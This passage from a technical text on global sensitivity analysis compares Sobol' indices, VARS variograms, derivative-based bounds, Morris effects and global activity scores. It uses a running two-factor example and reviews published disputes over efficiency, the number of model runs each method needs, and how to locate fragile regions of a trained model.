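$$\text{VARS-TO}_i = \frac{\gamma_i(h) + C_i(h)}{V}$$

VARS-TO is therefore an estimate of $T_i$. Puy and colleagues include it as one of eight total-order estimators in their software package. For the ripple, $C_2(h)$ is $0.005\cos 20\pi h$, the sum is 0.005 at every lag, and dividing by $V$ gives the correct index of 0.057.

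The assumptions come from geostatistics, which treats the gold content of a site as one outcome of a random process. The constant-mean assumption is that the process has the same expected value everywhere. Intrinsic stationarity adds that the variance of the difference between the values at two points depends only on the distance and direction between the points. Second-order stationarity is stricter, requiring a constant mean and a covariance that depends only on that distance and direction. A trained model is a fixed function, so applying these assumptions to it means treating its response surface as if it were one draw from such a process.

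An analyst can compute $\gamma_i(h)$ for any function because it is an average over inputs, but problems arise when the analyst moves from that average to other quantities. Geostatistics defines the variogram as half the variance of the difference between two outputs, which equals half the mean squared difference only if the mean difference is zero. Along $x_1$, the difference is $h$ at every starting point, so its variance across starting points is zero at all lags, while half its mean square is $h^2/2$. A program that used the variance would show no effect for the most important factor in the example.

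VARS-TO is also inaccurate along $x_1$. At a lag of 0.3, the points between 0.3 and 0.7 belong to two pairs each, and the points nearer the ends of the range belong to only one. With a trend, the most extreme outputs are at the ends, so the calculation gives them too little weight. The imbalance would not matter on a stationary surface, because the output would vary as much at the ends as in the middle. The error is small at a short lag and grows as the lag increases. If covariances are taken around the mean of the whole line, VARS-TO is 0.92 at a lag of 0.01, 0.79 at 0.1 and 0.72 at 0.3, while the true index is 0.94.

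Roughness that varies across the input space is a more serious violation when the aim is to find fragile regions. In the version of the running example where the ripple grows with $x_1$, $\gamma_2(0.05)$ is 0.013. If we average only over inputs with the same $x_1$, the value is 0 at one end of the range of $x_1$ and 0.04 at the other, so the overall figure is about a third of the largest value. Razavi and Gupta's patent application lists finding the regions where the output varies most among the aims of sensitivity analysis, but a directional variogram for the whole space cannot do this. It describes every part of a model well only if no region is much rougher than the others.

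### Whether importance can depend on scale

In *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, Arnald Puy, Samuele Lo Piano and Andrea Saltelli make the main objection to these measures. They dispute the framework's claims about computational efficiency, but their conceptual argument is that a sensitivity measure has to define what makes a factor important. Sobol' indices do this because they are tied to specific questions, such as which factor to determine first and which factors to fix. An index for a group of factors also helps to find the smallest set that would bring the output variance below a chosen threshold. In VARS, IVARS-10, IVARS-30, IVARS-50 and VARS-TO can all rank the factors differently, and the three ask which of these measures a decision-maker should use. They warn that without a definition fixed in advance, analysts might choose whichever method best suits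 their bias.

The running example justifies the warning. An analyst would rank $x_2$ first with $H$ set at 17 per cent of the range but $x_1$ first with $H$ at 19 per cent, and neither value would look odd in a published study.

Razavi and Gupta had given examples of what variance seems to miss. One compares two functions that have the same variance, although only one of them has several peaks. They found it counterintuitive to call the two equally sensitive, and the function with several peaks does have a higher variogram at lags up to about 0.2. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli replied that the functions are equally sensitive if the aim is to reduce uncertainty by learning the factor's true value. They accept that the difference could matter to someone studying the shape of a model's response. On this example, the two sides disagree only about which question a sensitivity analysis should be used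 to answer by default.

A better argument for VARS is that every measure depends on a scale, whether or not the analyst chooses it. Haghnegahdar and Razavi (2017), in *Insights into sensitivity analysis of Earth and environmental systems models*, describe derivative-based methods as focusing on small perturbations and variance-based methods as focusing on large ones. The description of variance-based methods fits the total-order index, since a new random draw of a factor usually lies far from the old value. But the scale of a Sobol' index follows from the input distribution, which the analyst has to justify anyway, so it is not arbitrary in the way that the 10, 30 and 50 per cent limits are.

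Another possible answer is to report results at several scales, and the software that Razavi, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2019) describe in *VARS-TOOL* produces a range of indices together. Few users have taken advantage of this. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli examined 86 studies that cited the original VARS papers and found that 33 had applied the method, 20 of them without a VARS author. Puy and colleagues could identify the measures used in 12 of those 20, and nine of the 12 reported only one, either IVARS-50 or VARS-TO. Low uptake four years after publication is weak evidence against a method. The choice of measures is more informative. IVARS-50 and VARS-TO are the two that most resemble a Sobol' total-order index, so most of these users ran an analysis that covers a range of scales but reported only the large-scale end.

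Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli concluded that VARS complements variance-based methods, especially for diagnosing how a model behaves, but does not replace them. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, which they co-wrote with Razavi and Gupta the same year, lists several distinct purposes for the field, including understanding how a system works, finding factors to fix or remove, deciding which data to collect, and supporting decisions. A single ranking of factors is unlikely to suit all of these purposes.

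The objection is much weaker when the application determines the lag. Suppose that both inputs of the running example come from sensors whose errors are equally likely to be any size up to 5 per cent of the range. Half the mean squared output error due to $x_i$ alone is then $\Gamma_i(0.05)/0.05$, which is 0.0004 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$. Importance here means how much output error a sensor causes, so the sensor for $x_2$ is the one to improve. The default limits of 10, 30 and 50 per cent have no such justification unless the errors are that large.

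## How the variance, variogram and derivative measures are related

Total-order indices, variograms and derivative-based measures are all based on the average squared change in output when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. They differ in how far that factor moves. Derivative-based measures use infinitesimal steps, variograms use steps of a chosen length, and total-order indices use steps between two random values of the factor. An analyst who knows the directional variogram $\gamma_i(h)$ at every lag can therefore compute the other two measures.

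### Very short steps

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, define the derivative-based measure of a factor as its mean squared partial derivative:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

On a smooth surface, a short step of length $h$ changes the output by about $h$ times the derivative. Squaring this, halving it and averaging gives

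$$\gamma_i(h) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,\nu_i$$

In the running example, the slope along $x_1$ is 1 everywhere, so $\nu_1$ is 1 and the formula is exact at every lag. For the ripple, $\nu_2$ is $2\pi^2$, or about 19.7. At a lag of 0.01, the formula gives 0.00099, close to the true value of 0.00095. At 0.05, it gives 0.025, which is 2.5 times the true value. A step of that length can go from a crest to a trough, so the slope at its start poorly predicts the function's value at its end.

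The derivative-based measure is about twenty times as large for $x_2$ as for $x_1$, whereas the total-order index is about seventeen times as large for $x_1$ as for $x_2$.

### Steps between two random values

If we fix every factor except $x_i$ and draw two independent values of $x_i$, half the mean squared difference between the two outputs equals the output variance along that line. This is because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. Averaging this output variance over the other factors gives Jansen's formula for $T_iV$.

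To bring in the variogram, sort the pairs of values by distance. If $x_i$ is uniform from 0 to 1, the distance $h$ between two draws has probability density $2(1-h)$. Long distances are rare because a step of length $h$ fits into the range only if the lower value lies between 0 and $1-h$. Among all pairs at distance $h$, the lower value is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval, and averaging over those positions is how the directional variogram is defined. For independent uniform factors, therefore,

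$$T_i V = \int_0^1 2(1-h)\,\gamma_i(h)\,dh$$

The total-order index is a weighted average of the variogram over all lags, divided by $V$. For $x_1$, where $\gamma_1(h) = h^2/2$, the average is $\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{1}{12}$, the variance of a uniform factor. For the ripple, the average is 0.005, which is also correct.

Lags above half the range have only a quarter of the total weight, but they contribute 69 per cent of $T_1V$ because a trend produces its largest changes over long distances. IVARS-50 leaves out these lags and weights the rest equally, so it measures something different from a total-order index, even if their rankings are similar.

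The relation behind VARS-TO, $T_iV = \gamma_i(h) + C_i(h)$, needs only one lag, but *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* notes that it assumes the output has the same mean and variance at both ends of the step. The weighted average doesn't need this assumption or a smooth surface, but it does need the whole variogram. A similar identity holds for independent, non-uniform factors if the analyst replaces $2(1-h)$ with the density of the distance between two draws and weights the pairs at each lag in proportion to their probability.

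*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes VARS-TO, computed at a lag of 0.1, as proportional to $T_i$. When the paper applied both measures to SimplyP, a catchment model, the same two parameters dominated. This agreement supports the assumptions only weakly, because VARS-TO can underestimate an index, as it does for $x_1$, without changing the ranking.

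Razavi, Gupta and Haghnegahdar (2016), in *What Constitutes a "Good" Sensitivity Analysis?*, went further and claimed to have proved that the Morris and Sobol' methods are special cases of VARS. The weighted average supports a version of this claim for total-order indices of independent factors, but the claim does not extend to first-order indices. Suppose that one model's output is $x_1 - 0.5$, and a second model's output is either $x_1 - 0.5$ or its negative, depending on whether another factor is above or below its midpoint. Every squared change along $x_1$ is the same in both models, and so is $\gamma_1$, but $S_1$ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

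If a directional variogram levels off at long lags, it does so near $T_iV$. Razavi gives the limit as the whole output variance, $V$, which would be right if the outputs at the two ends of a long step were unrelated. But the two ends of a step along one factor share the values of all the other factors, so whatever those contribute on their own cancels out. In the example, $\gamma_2$ never exceeds 0.01, while $V$ is 0.088.

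### The Sobol'–Kucherenko bound

Ilya Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko proved that, for uniform factors, the derivative-based measure puts a ceiling on the total-order index:

$$T_i V \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2}$$

The upper bound for $x_1$ is 0.101, not far above the true value of 0.083. For the ripple, the upper bound is 2.0, which is 400 times the true value of 0.005.

We can see why by writing the output along $x_i$ as a sum of cosine waves $\cos(k\pi x_i)$, where $k$ is the number of half-waves that fit into the range. Each wave has a mean squared slope of $k^2\pi^2$ times its variance. Since $k$ is at least 1, the mean squared slope of the whole sum is at least $\pi^2$ times its variance, which is the bound. The ratio of the bound to the true value is the average of $k^2$, with each wave weighted by its share of the variance. Most of a straight line's variance comes from the wave with $k =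 1$, so its ratio is only 1.2. The ripple completes twenty half-waves, so its ratio is $20^2 = 400$.

A loose bound therefore means that the output varies along that factor over distances much shorter than the factor's range. If the total-order index is also low, the variations are small. The square root of the ratio suggests the distance over which to look for them. In the example it is 20, and a twentieth of the range is the distance from a crest to the next trough. But a single steep ramp can also make the bound loose. An output that is flat except for a rise of 1 over the middle hundredth of the range has a ratio of about 41, and a search for ripples elsewhere would find none.

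Most users instead want the bound to find factors they can safely fix. A small $\nu_i$ guarantees a small $T_i$, so the bound is good for ruling factors out. It is less useful for ranking the rest. In a standard eight-factor test function, Kucherenko and Iooss obtained a bound of 3.8 for an index that cannot exceed 1. The ranking was still correct because every factor in that function acts through the same V-shaped curve and every bound was 4.9 times its index.

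If the factors act through curves of different shapes, the ranking can change. Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, return to a function that Sobol' and Kucherenko devised to show this:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)^5$$

The total-order indices of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.289, but their derivative-based measures are 1.2 and 3.3. The measure for $x_2$ is larger because the fifth power makes the surface steep along $x_2$ near the ends of its range. This is a counterexample to the derivative-based measure only if the goal is to rank factors by variance. $x_2$ does deserve more attention when looking for places where a small error matters.

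The constant $1/\pi^2$ is the best possible for uniform factors. For a normally distributed factor, the factor's variance replaces $1/\pi^2$. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the bound to a wider class of continuous distributions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalizes it to versions that weight slopes differently across the range. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses that the value of this kind of screening depends strongly on the accuracy of the inequality. But a better inequality can't tighten the bound much for a ripple. One weighted version in Kucherenko and Iooss's survey, which multiplies each squared slope by $x_i(1-x_i)/2$, is exact for $x_1$ but still over 300 times too large for $x_2$.

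*Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) warns that the bound for interactions is even looser. It uses the crossed derivative, the rate at which the slope along one factor changes as a second factor moves. If the crossed derivative is zero everywhere, the two factors do not interact. But in the version of the running example where the ripple grows with $x_1$, the bound on the interaction's variance is 0.81, and the true value is 0.0017.

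None of these bounds applies to a model whose output jumps. A decision tree has a slope of zero at almost every input, so averaging its exact squared derivatives gives $\nu_i = 0$ for every factor, including the ones that determine the prediction. The same is true of a random forest, which averages many trees. Neural networks with the usual activation functions have no jumps in their scores, so the bounds hold for the scores but not for the final decision.

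### Morris effects and global activity scores

Two further methods divide the change in output by the length of a finite step. Max Morris proposed the older one in 1991 as a cheap way to screen models with many factors. He placed each factor on a grid of equally spaced levels and computed the elementary effect

$$\mathrm{EE}_i(x) = \frac{f(x+\Delta e_i)-f(x)}{\Delta}$$

from several random starting points, where the step $\Delta$ is a fixed multiple of the grid spacing. The mean of these effects, $\mu_i$, measures overall influence, and their standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, is high if the effect is curved or depends on other factors. Positive and negative effects can cancel in $\mu_i$, so later users prefer $\mu_i^*$, the mean of their absolute values. Apart from the use of a grid, the mean squared elementary effect is $2\gamma_i(\Delta)/\Delta^2$, a rescaled variogram at a single lag.

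That lag is usually long. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that the method therefore cannot properly account for features much shorter than $\Delta$. In the running example, a grid of eleven levels misses the ripple completely because its points are 0.1 apart. On a grid of four levels with a step of two-thirds, every elementary effect of $x_2$ is −0.13. Their standard deviation is zero, so the ripple looks exactly like a gentle downward slope.

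Ruilong Yue and Giray Ökten's global activity scores use random steps instead of a fixed one. For each factor, they take the slope between two independent draws, with the other factors fixed, and average its square. They collect these averages, along with the corresponding averages for pairs of factors, in a matrix, and find the directions in which the function changes most. A factor's score depends on how much it contributes to the leading directions. If the analyst keeps all the directions, the score is simply the mean squared slope, which for independent uniform factors is

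$$\int_0^1 2(1-h)\,\frac{2\gamma_i(h)}{h^2}\,dh$$

This is the same weighting of lags as in the total-order index, except that dividing by $h^2$ shifts the emphasis back towards short steps. In the running example, the score is 1 for $x_1$ and about 1.85 for $x_2$. The ratio of the two scores thus lies between that of the derivative-based measure, which is twenty times as high for $x_2$ as for $x_1$, and that of the total-order index, which is higher for $x_1$.

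Yue and Ökten designed the score for models with noisy outputs. They tested it on a function of ten factors with linear terms and two interactions, adding random noise of standard deviation $k$ to each run. They estimated the derivatives with steps of 0.001. The noise adds $2k^2$ to the mean squared difference between two runs, which is then divided by the square of the step. With $k = 0.01$, this adds 200 to every factor's $\nu_i$, while the largest $\nu_i$ without noise is 108.

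| Noise ($k$) | Derivative-based measure | Global activity score, all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same ranking as total-order indices | Same ranking |
| 0.01 | Most factors in the right order, relative sizes badly distorted | Almost identical to total-order indices |
| 0.1 | Fails to identify the important factors | Same ranking except for two factors |
| 1 | Fails | Overrates the least important factors |

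The improvement probably comes from using longer steps and not from anything else in the score. Yue and Ökten report that Morris's $\mu_i^*$, a much simpler measure, was at least as robust on this function. In theory, independent noise makes the global activity score infinite, because two draws can be arbitrarily close together and the noise does not shrink with the distance between them. The computed scores stayed finite because the numerical integration used only a few points on each side of each draw, most of them well away from it.

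In a second test, Yue and Ökten analysed the voltage at one point of a 14-node power network, with the power at each node as a factor. One node had the second-largest total-order index, 0.22, but accounted for almost none of the summed derivative-based measures. The global activity scores ranked it third. Yue and Ökten count agreement with the total-order index as success throughout, which makes sense for a noisy simulation. But if a trained model always returns the same output for the same input, fast variation is a property of the model, and a measure that gives little weight to it may miss the fragile regions. An analyst can check which case applies by running the model several times on identical inputs and seeing whether the outputs differ.

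### What each measure detects

The table compares the measures on four features of a response surface. Here a jump is a sudden change between two levels at one value of a factor, and a ripple is small compared with the model's overall variation.

| Measure | Long slope | Fast, small ripple | Isolated jump | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | Detects | Almost misses | Detects, unless nearly all inputs lie on one side | Misses |
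| Total-order index | Detects | Almost misses | Detects, unless nearly all inputs lie on one side | Includes; the gap from the first-order index isolates it |
| Variogram at a short lag | Gives a low value | Detects, if the lag is not a whole number of ripples | Detects, if sampled steps cross it | Includes, but does not isolate |
| Derivative-based measure | Detects | Detects strongly | Misses with exact derivatives; otherwise depends on the step | Includes; crossed derivatives isolate it |
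| Morris effects with a long step | Detects | Misses, or mistakes for a slope | Detects, but can mistake for a slope | Raises $\sigma_i$, as curvature also does |
| Global activity score | Detects | Detects, less strongly than derivatives | Detects, but the value depends on how close the draws are | Includes, but does not isolate |

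## How many model runs each measure needs, and the dispute over efficiency

An analyst can rarely calculate these measures exactly for a trained model, so has to estimate them from a sample of model runs. The number of runs depends on the number of factors, $k$, and on the design, meaning the set of inputs the analyst runs the model on. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the estimator, the formula that turns the outputs into an index.

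### Swapping columns between two samples

The usual design for Sobol' indices starts with two tables of randomly drawn inputs, $A$ and $B$. Each has $N$ rows, one per input, and $k$ columns, one per factor. For each factor $i$, the analyst makes another table, $A_B^{(i)}$, by copying $A and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Evaluating the model on every row of all these tables takes $N(k+2)$ runs.

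Each row of $A_B^{(i)}$ differs from the same row of $A$ only in factor $i$, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates $T_iV$, by Jansen's formula. The same row of $B$ shares only factor $i$ with $A_B^{(i)}$, so only that factor can make their outputs covary, and the covariance estimates $S_iV$. Because the runs on $A$ and $B$ are reused for all $k$ factors, the design takes only 12,000 runs with ten factors and $N = 1{,}000$. An analyst who needs only the total-order indices can leave out the runs on $B$, which reduces the total to $N(k+1)$, or 11,000.

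### Stars, and a simpler design for a single lag

Star sampling, the design that Razavi and Gupta proposed for variograms, starts with $m$ random inputs called centres. Through each centre the analyst draws one line per factor and places points along it at a spacing of $\Delta h$. A line has $1/\Delta h$ points including the centre, which all $k$ lines share, so the total is

$$m\left[k\left(\frac{1}{\Delta h}-1\right)+1\right]$$

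With ten factors and a spacing of 0.1, each star takes 91 runs, and 100 stars take 9,100. Each line has nine pairs of points at lag 0.1, eight at lag 0.2, and so on, for a total of 45. Shorter lags need more runs. At a spacing of 0.01, 100 stars would take 99,100.

If the application fixes the lag $h$, the analyst can reduce computation by keeping table $A$ and adding $h$ to every value in column $i$ instead of swapping the column. The starting values need to be drawn so that they stay in range after the step. This design takes $N(k+1)$ runs and gives $N$ pairs per factor at exactly the right lag. The Sobol' design would be wasteful here, because only about 20 of its 1,000 pairs per factor are within 0.01 of each other.

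| Measure | Runs | With ten factors |
|---|---|---|
| All total-order indices | $N(k+1)$ | 11,000 ($N$ = 1,000) |
| All first-order and total-order indices | $N(k+2)$ | 12,000 ($N$ = 1,000) |
| Variograms at lags of 0.1 and its multiples | $m[k(1/\Delta h-1)+1]$ | 9,100 ($m$ = 100) |
| Variograms at lags of 0.01 and its multiples | $m[k(1/\Delta h-1)+1]$ | 99,100 ($m$ = 100) |
| Variograms at one chosen lag | $N(k+1)$ | 11,000 ($N$ = 1,000) |

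### Why equal run counts do not mean equal accuracy

The 9,100 runs of the star design give 4,500 pairs per factor, compared with 1,000 for the Sobol' design. But all 45 pairs on a line share the same values of the other nine factors, so the star design tests each factor in only 100 settings of the rest, whereas the Sobol' design tests it in 1,000. How much this matters depends on how the factors interact in the model.

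We can show this by adding eight factors with no effect to the running example, so that $k$ is 10, and allowing about 9,100 runs to estimate $T_2V$. This gives the Sobol' design 827 rows. Stars with a spacing of 0.1 would miss the ripple, so we use a spacing of 0.02, which leaves enough runs for 18 stars. If the ripple has a constant height, every line along $x_2$ shows the same ripple, and the stars are accurate to within 1 per cent, while the Sobol' design has a typical error of 4 per cent. If the ripple grows with $x_1$, the typical error rises to only 6 per cent for the Sobol' design but to 21 per cent for the stars, because 18 random values of $x_1$ are too few to average over. Adding points to the lines would not reduce this error.

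### The claim that VARS is far more efficient

In their 2016 conference abstract, Razavi and colleagues claimed that star-based VARS was at least one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the Morris and Sobol' methods. For VARS-TO, the framework's estimate of the total-order index, the comparison with Sobol' indices rested on three test cases, which *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* summarizes:

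| Model | Factors | Runs for VARS-TO | Runs for the Sobol' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 6 | 60 | More than 6,000 |
| HYMOD, a river-flow model | 5 | 500 | 10,000 |
| MESH, a land-surface model | 45 | 5,000 | More than 100,000 |

In the first two cases, the counts are the number of runs needed to rank the factors correctly. In the third, they are the number of runs after which the estimates stabilized.

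Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli objected that the artificial function is purely additive. Without interactions, one line per factor contains all the relevant information, and 60 runs is barely more than one star with a spacing of 0.1. They argued that the fair comparison is with a first-order estimator that also uses a single line per factor. That estimator ranked all the factors correctly after 896 runs, which reduces the advantage of VARS-TO from a factor of 100 to about 15. When they compared the average error in the index values instead of the ranking, the first-order estimator was up to 100 times more accurate.

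A fifteenfold advantage is still large, and the three critics accept that VARS-TO is the better choice for ranking the factors of an additive model when few model runs are available. They consider additive models unlikely in environmental science. Some trained models are additive by construction, such as a logistic regression without interaction terms when the output is the log-odds, but their coefficients already give each factor's effect.

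The other two models do have interactions, and for these the critics mainly objected to the Sobol' estimator that Razavi and Gupta had used. It comes from a 2008 textbook whose lead author was Saltelli, one of the critics. It multiplies outputs together instead of squaring the differences between them. In effect, it estimates $T_iV$ as the mean of $f(A)^2$ minus the mean of $f(B)\,f(B_A^{(i)})$, where $B_A^{(i)}$ is $B$ with column $i$ taken from $A$.

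For $x_2$ in the original running example, this means subtracting 0.333 from 0.338, which leaves 0.005. The two averages come from different random inputs, so their errors do not cancel. With $N = 1{,}000$, the standard error of $T_2$ is about 0.16, almost three times the index itself, and many samples would give a negative estimate. Jansen's formula has a standard error of about 0.003 for the same $N$. Almost any competent method would look efficient compared with the older formula on a problem like this.

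### Randomized benchmarks

A single test function can favour one estimator by accident. To avoid this, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) drew the test conditions at random in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Each test function combined up to ten basic shapes, such as straight lines, waves and jumps, with random weights and interactions. They also varied the number of factors from 3 to 100, the total number of runs from 10 to 1,000, the sampling method and the input distribution.

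VARS-TO and Jansen's estimator were among the best of the eight at ranking factors. For both, the median correlation between estimated and true ranks was about 0.9, compared with about 0.35 for the 2008 formula. The original claim that VARS ranks factors much better than the 2008 formula was therefore correct, but several Sobol' estimators also do much better than that formula.

VARS-TO did much worse on the index values, with average errors above 100 in some trials, although a true index cannot exceed 1. Puy and colleagues attributed this to a bias that grows with the spacing, which they had set at 0.2. The bias has the same direction for every factor, so it leaves the ranking intact. The bias may explain moderate errors, but the largest ones probably have another cause. They occurred mostly where the budget was small for the number of factors. With 100 factors, a star takes 401 runs at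 this spacing, so 1,000 runs allow only two or three stars. If the outputs at those few centres are similar, the estimated variance in the denominator is close to zero and the estimated index can become very large.

To reply directly to the VARS claims, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli repeated the experiment with only VARS-TO and Jansen's estimator. They ran 4,096 trials with 3 to 50 factors and many more interactions, and varied the number of stars (3 to 50) and the spacing (0.01 to 0.2). They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and reference values from a larger sample.

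| | Median correlation | 95 per cent of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen | 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| VARS-TO | 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.99 |

VARS-TO was slightly better only when the budget was below about 50 runs per factor. It did worst with normally distributed inputs. Star sampling places points evenly between 0 and 1, then converts them to the required distribution. When that distribution is normal, a point at exactly 1 becomes infinite. The three critics replaced 1 with 0.999, but points near the ends still became extreme values. Excluding the normal distribution narrowed the gap, with VARS-TO between 0.94 and 0.99 and Jansen between 0.96 and 0.99. The share of active interactions made no difference to VARS-TO.

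The reference values came from Jansen's formula, but this is unlikely to have favoured it much, since the formula has no systematic bias and the reference sample was large. Correlation is also unaffected by any bias that scales or shifts all the indices together, which if anything helps VARS-TO. The evidence therefore suggests that the two estimators are about equally efficient, not that one is 20 to 100 times more efficient. But these trials tested only total-order indices and did not measure how many runs it takes to estimate a variogram at a short lag. Short-lag variograms matter more for fragile regions, and no Sobol' estimator provides them.

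### Agreement between rankings, and the choice of ranges

If different methods give the same answer, it matters less which one an analyst has enough model runs to use. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three environmental simulators: GR6J, a river-flow model with six parameters; SimplyP, a catchment model, with 13 parameters varied; and STICS, a crop model, with 12 of its roughly 200 parameters varied. The paper compared Morris effects, Sobol' indices and VARS-TO with four methods that fit a statistical model to the simulator's inputs and outputs and take each input's importance from the fit: linear regression, a regression tree, a random forest and Gaussian process regression.

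They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the methods give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement. For one output of each simulator, $W$ was 0.80 for GR6J, 0.89 for SimplyP and 0.83 for STICS. These values are high, but the most influential parameters were easy to identify. In GR6J, two parameters accounted for 99 per cent of the sum of the total-order indices, and in STICS one accounted for 63 per cent.

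Methods that rank parameters similarly can also differ greatly in how much importance they assign to each one. For phosphorus in SimplyP, linear regression gave the two most important parameters equal weights of 0.25. Their total-order indices, scaled in the same way, were 0.54 and 0.14. An analyst deciding where to spend money on better data could reach different conclusions from the two sets of numbers.

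Newman and colleagues also left out the IVARS measures, which were the most likely to disagree, because they lacked software to compute them in R, the language they used. They acknowledge that including IVARS would have given a fairer picture of the variogram approach. All the Sobol' and VARS results they report therefore describe variation over a factor's whole range.

Newman and colleagues stress the choice of input ranges more than the choice of method. In STICS, some parameter combinations produced plants with an impossible amount of leaf, so they narrowed the ranges until no such plants appeared. They warn that overly wide ranges can change the ranking considerably, but they do not report how much it changed in their own case.

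In the running example, the total-order index of $x_2$ is 0.057 when $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1. Narrowing that range to 0 to 0.5 raises the index to 0.19, and narrowing it to 0.45 to 0.55 raises it to 0.86. The ripple doesn't change, and neither does its variogram at any given lag. More runs would only make the estimate more precise for whichever range the analyst chose. As one remedy, Newman and colleagues mention drawing the ranges at random from plausible values and repeating the whole analysis for each draw.

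### Confidence intervals by resampling

A second sample would give slightly different indices, and the bootstrap estimates the size of this variation without new model runs. For the Sobol' design, the analyst draws $N$ row numbers at random from the existing $N$, with repeats allowed, takes those rows from every table, and recomputes the indices. The analyst repeats this perhaps 500 times and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval.

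The analyst has to resample independent units. In the Sobol' design, a unit is a row together with all its swapped versions, and in star sampling it is a whole star. Resampling individual pairs from a star would treat 45 overlapping pairs as independent and make the interval too narrow. Razavi and Gupta developed a bootstrap for star sampling that also assesses how reliable the ranking of factors is. To assess this, an analyst can count how often each factor keeps its rank across the resamples.

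For $x_2$ in the running example, 1,000 rows and Jansen's formula would typically give an interval from about 0.05 to 0.06. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many runs. Rankings can also take many runs to stabilize. Newman and colleagues found that some rankings for SimplyP and STICS still changed when the number of parameter combinations increased from 3,000 to 10,000.

A narrow bootstrap interval can still be badly wrong, because the bootstrap only resamples outputs the analyst already has. With a spacing of 0.1, every star misses the ripple, so every resample gives $x_2$ an index of exactly zero, and the interval has zero width at the wrong value. The same happens if the sample contains no point from a narrow band where the model fails.

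### The cost of calling a trained model

For most methods, Newman and colleagues spent most of their computing time running the simulators. On a laptop, 10,000 runs took about two minutes for SimplyP and two hours for STICS, while calculating most of the measures took another minute or two. Trained models that use a few dozen columns of data are usually fast and can process thousands of rows at once. If a model takes a millisecond per input, the 12,000 runs of the Sobol' design take 12 seconds. Even a method that needed 100 times as many runs would finish in 20 minutes, so the dispute over efficiency matters little in practice for such a model.

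The number of runs also matters when each call is slow. At five seconds per answer, which is plausible for a large language model writing a paragraph, 12,000 runs one after another take almost 17 hours. Running them in parallel takes less time but costs the same. If the model's answers are partly random, averaging ten answers per input cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth but requires ten times as many runs.

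The number of factors can be an even bigger problem. For the digit classifier with 784 pixels, the Sobol' design with $N = 1{,}000$ would need 786,000 runs. Derivative-based measures avoid most of these runs for a neural network, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope along every input in a single pass. But if the surface is rough, these slopes are a poor guide to how the output changes over steps of a realistic size.

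When a simulator is too slow, analysts often fit a fast statistical model, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs and analyse the emulator instead. This works well for total-order indices if the surface is smooth. It is risky when searching for fragile regions, because an emulator fitted to widely spaced runs will usually smooth out the narrow ripples and jumps that the analyst is looking for.

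## Locating the inputs where the output changes sharply

A Sobol' index and a directional variogram are each averages over the whole input space, so even with unlimited model runs they would not show where a model is fragile. To find a fragile region, the analyst has to keep the individual comparisons that go into the average and the inputs they came from.

### A ripple confined to a strip

Suppose the ripple in the running example exists only where $x_1$ exceeds 0.9:

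$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 0.1\,\sin(20\pi x_2) & \text{if } x_1 > 0.9 \\ x_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The total-order index of $x_2$ falls from 5.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Its variogram at a lag of 0.05 falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The lower value is an average over the strip, where the variogram is still 0.01, and everywhere else, where it is zero, so it does not describe the typical roughness at any input.

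A very different model, with a ripple of height 0.032 across the whole input space, would have the same $T_2$ as the model with the strip and the same variogram of $x_2$ at every lag. The table compares the two models for steps of 0.05 along $x_2$, with a tolerance of 0.005, which allows output changes of up to 0.1.

| | Ripple of height 0.1 in the strip | Ripple of height 0.032 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
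| $T_2$ | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| $\gamma_2(0.05)$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $S_2$ | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| Largest change in output | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| Share of inputs that are fragile | 6.7% | 0% |

The first-order index differs, but the gap between $S_2$ and $T_2$ in the strip model shows only that the ripple depends on $x_1$, not where the ripple occurs.

### Maps of local roughness

The simplest remedy is to keep the local roughness values instead of averaging them. The single-lag variogram design already gives $r(x,h)$ at $N$ random inputs, so the analyst can store each value next to the input's factor values without evaluating the model again.

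The analyst can then plot $r$ against each factor, or colour the points by $r$ on a plot of two factors. For steps of 0.05 along $x_2$ in the strip model, a plot against $x_1$ is flat at zero up to 0.9, and beyond that the points scatter between 0 and 0.02. A sample of 1,000 inputs would include about 67 fragile ones. Each factor needs its own map, because the factor being changed is often not the one that determines where the change affects the output. Here, the steps are along $x_2$, but the fragile region begins at $x_1 = 0.9$.

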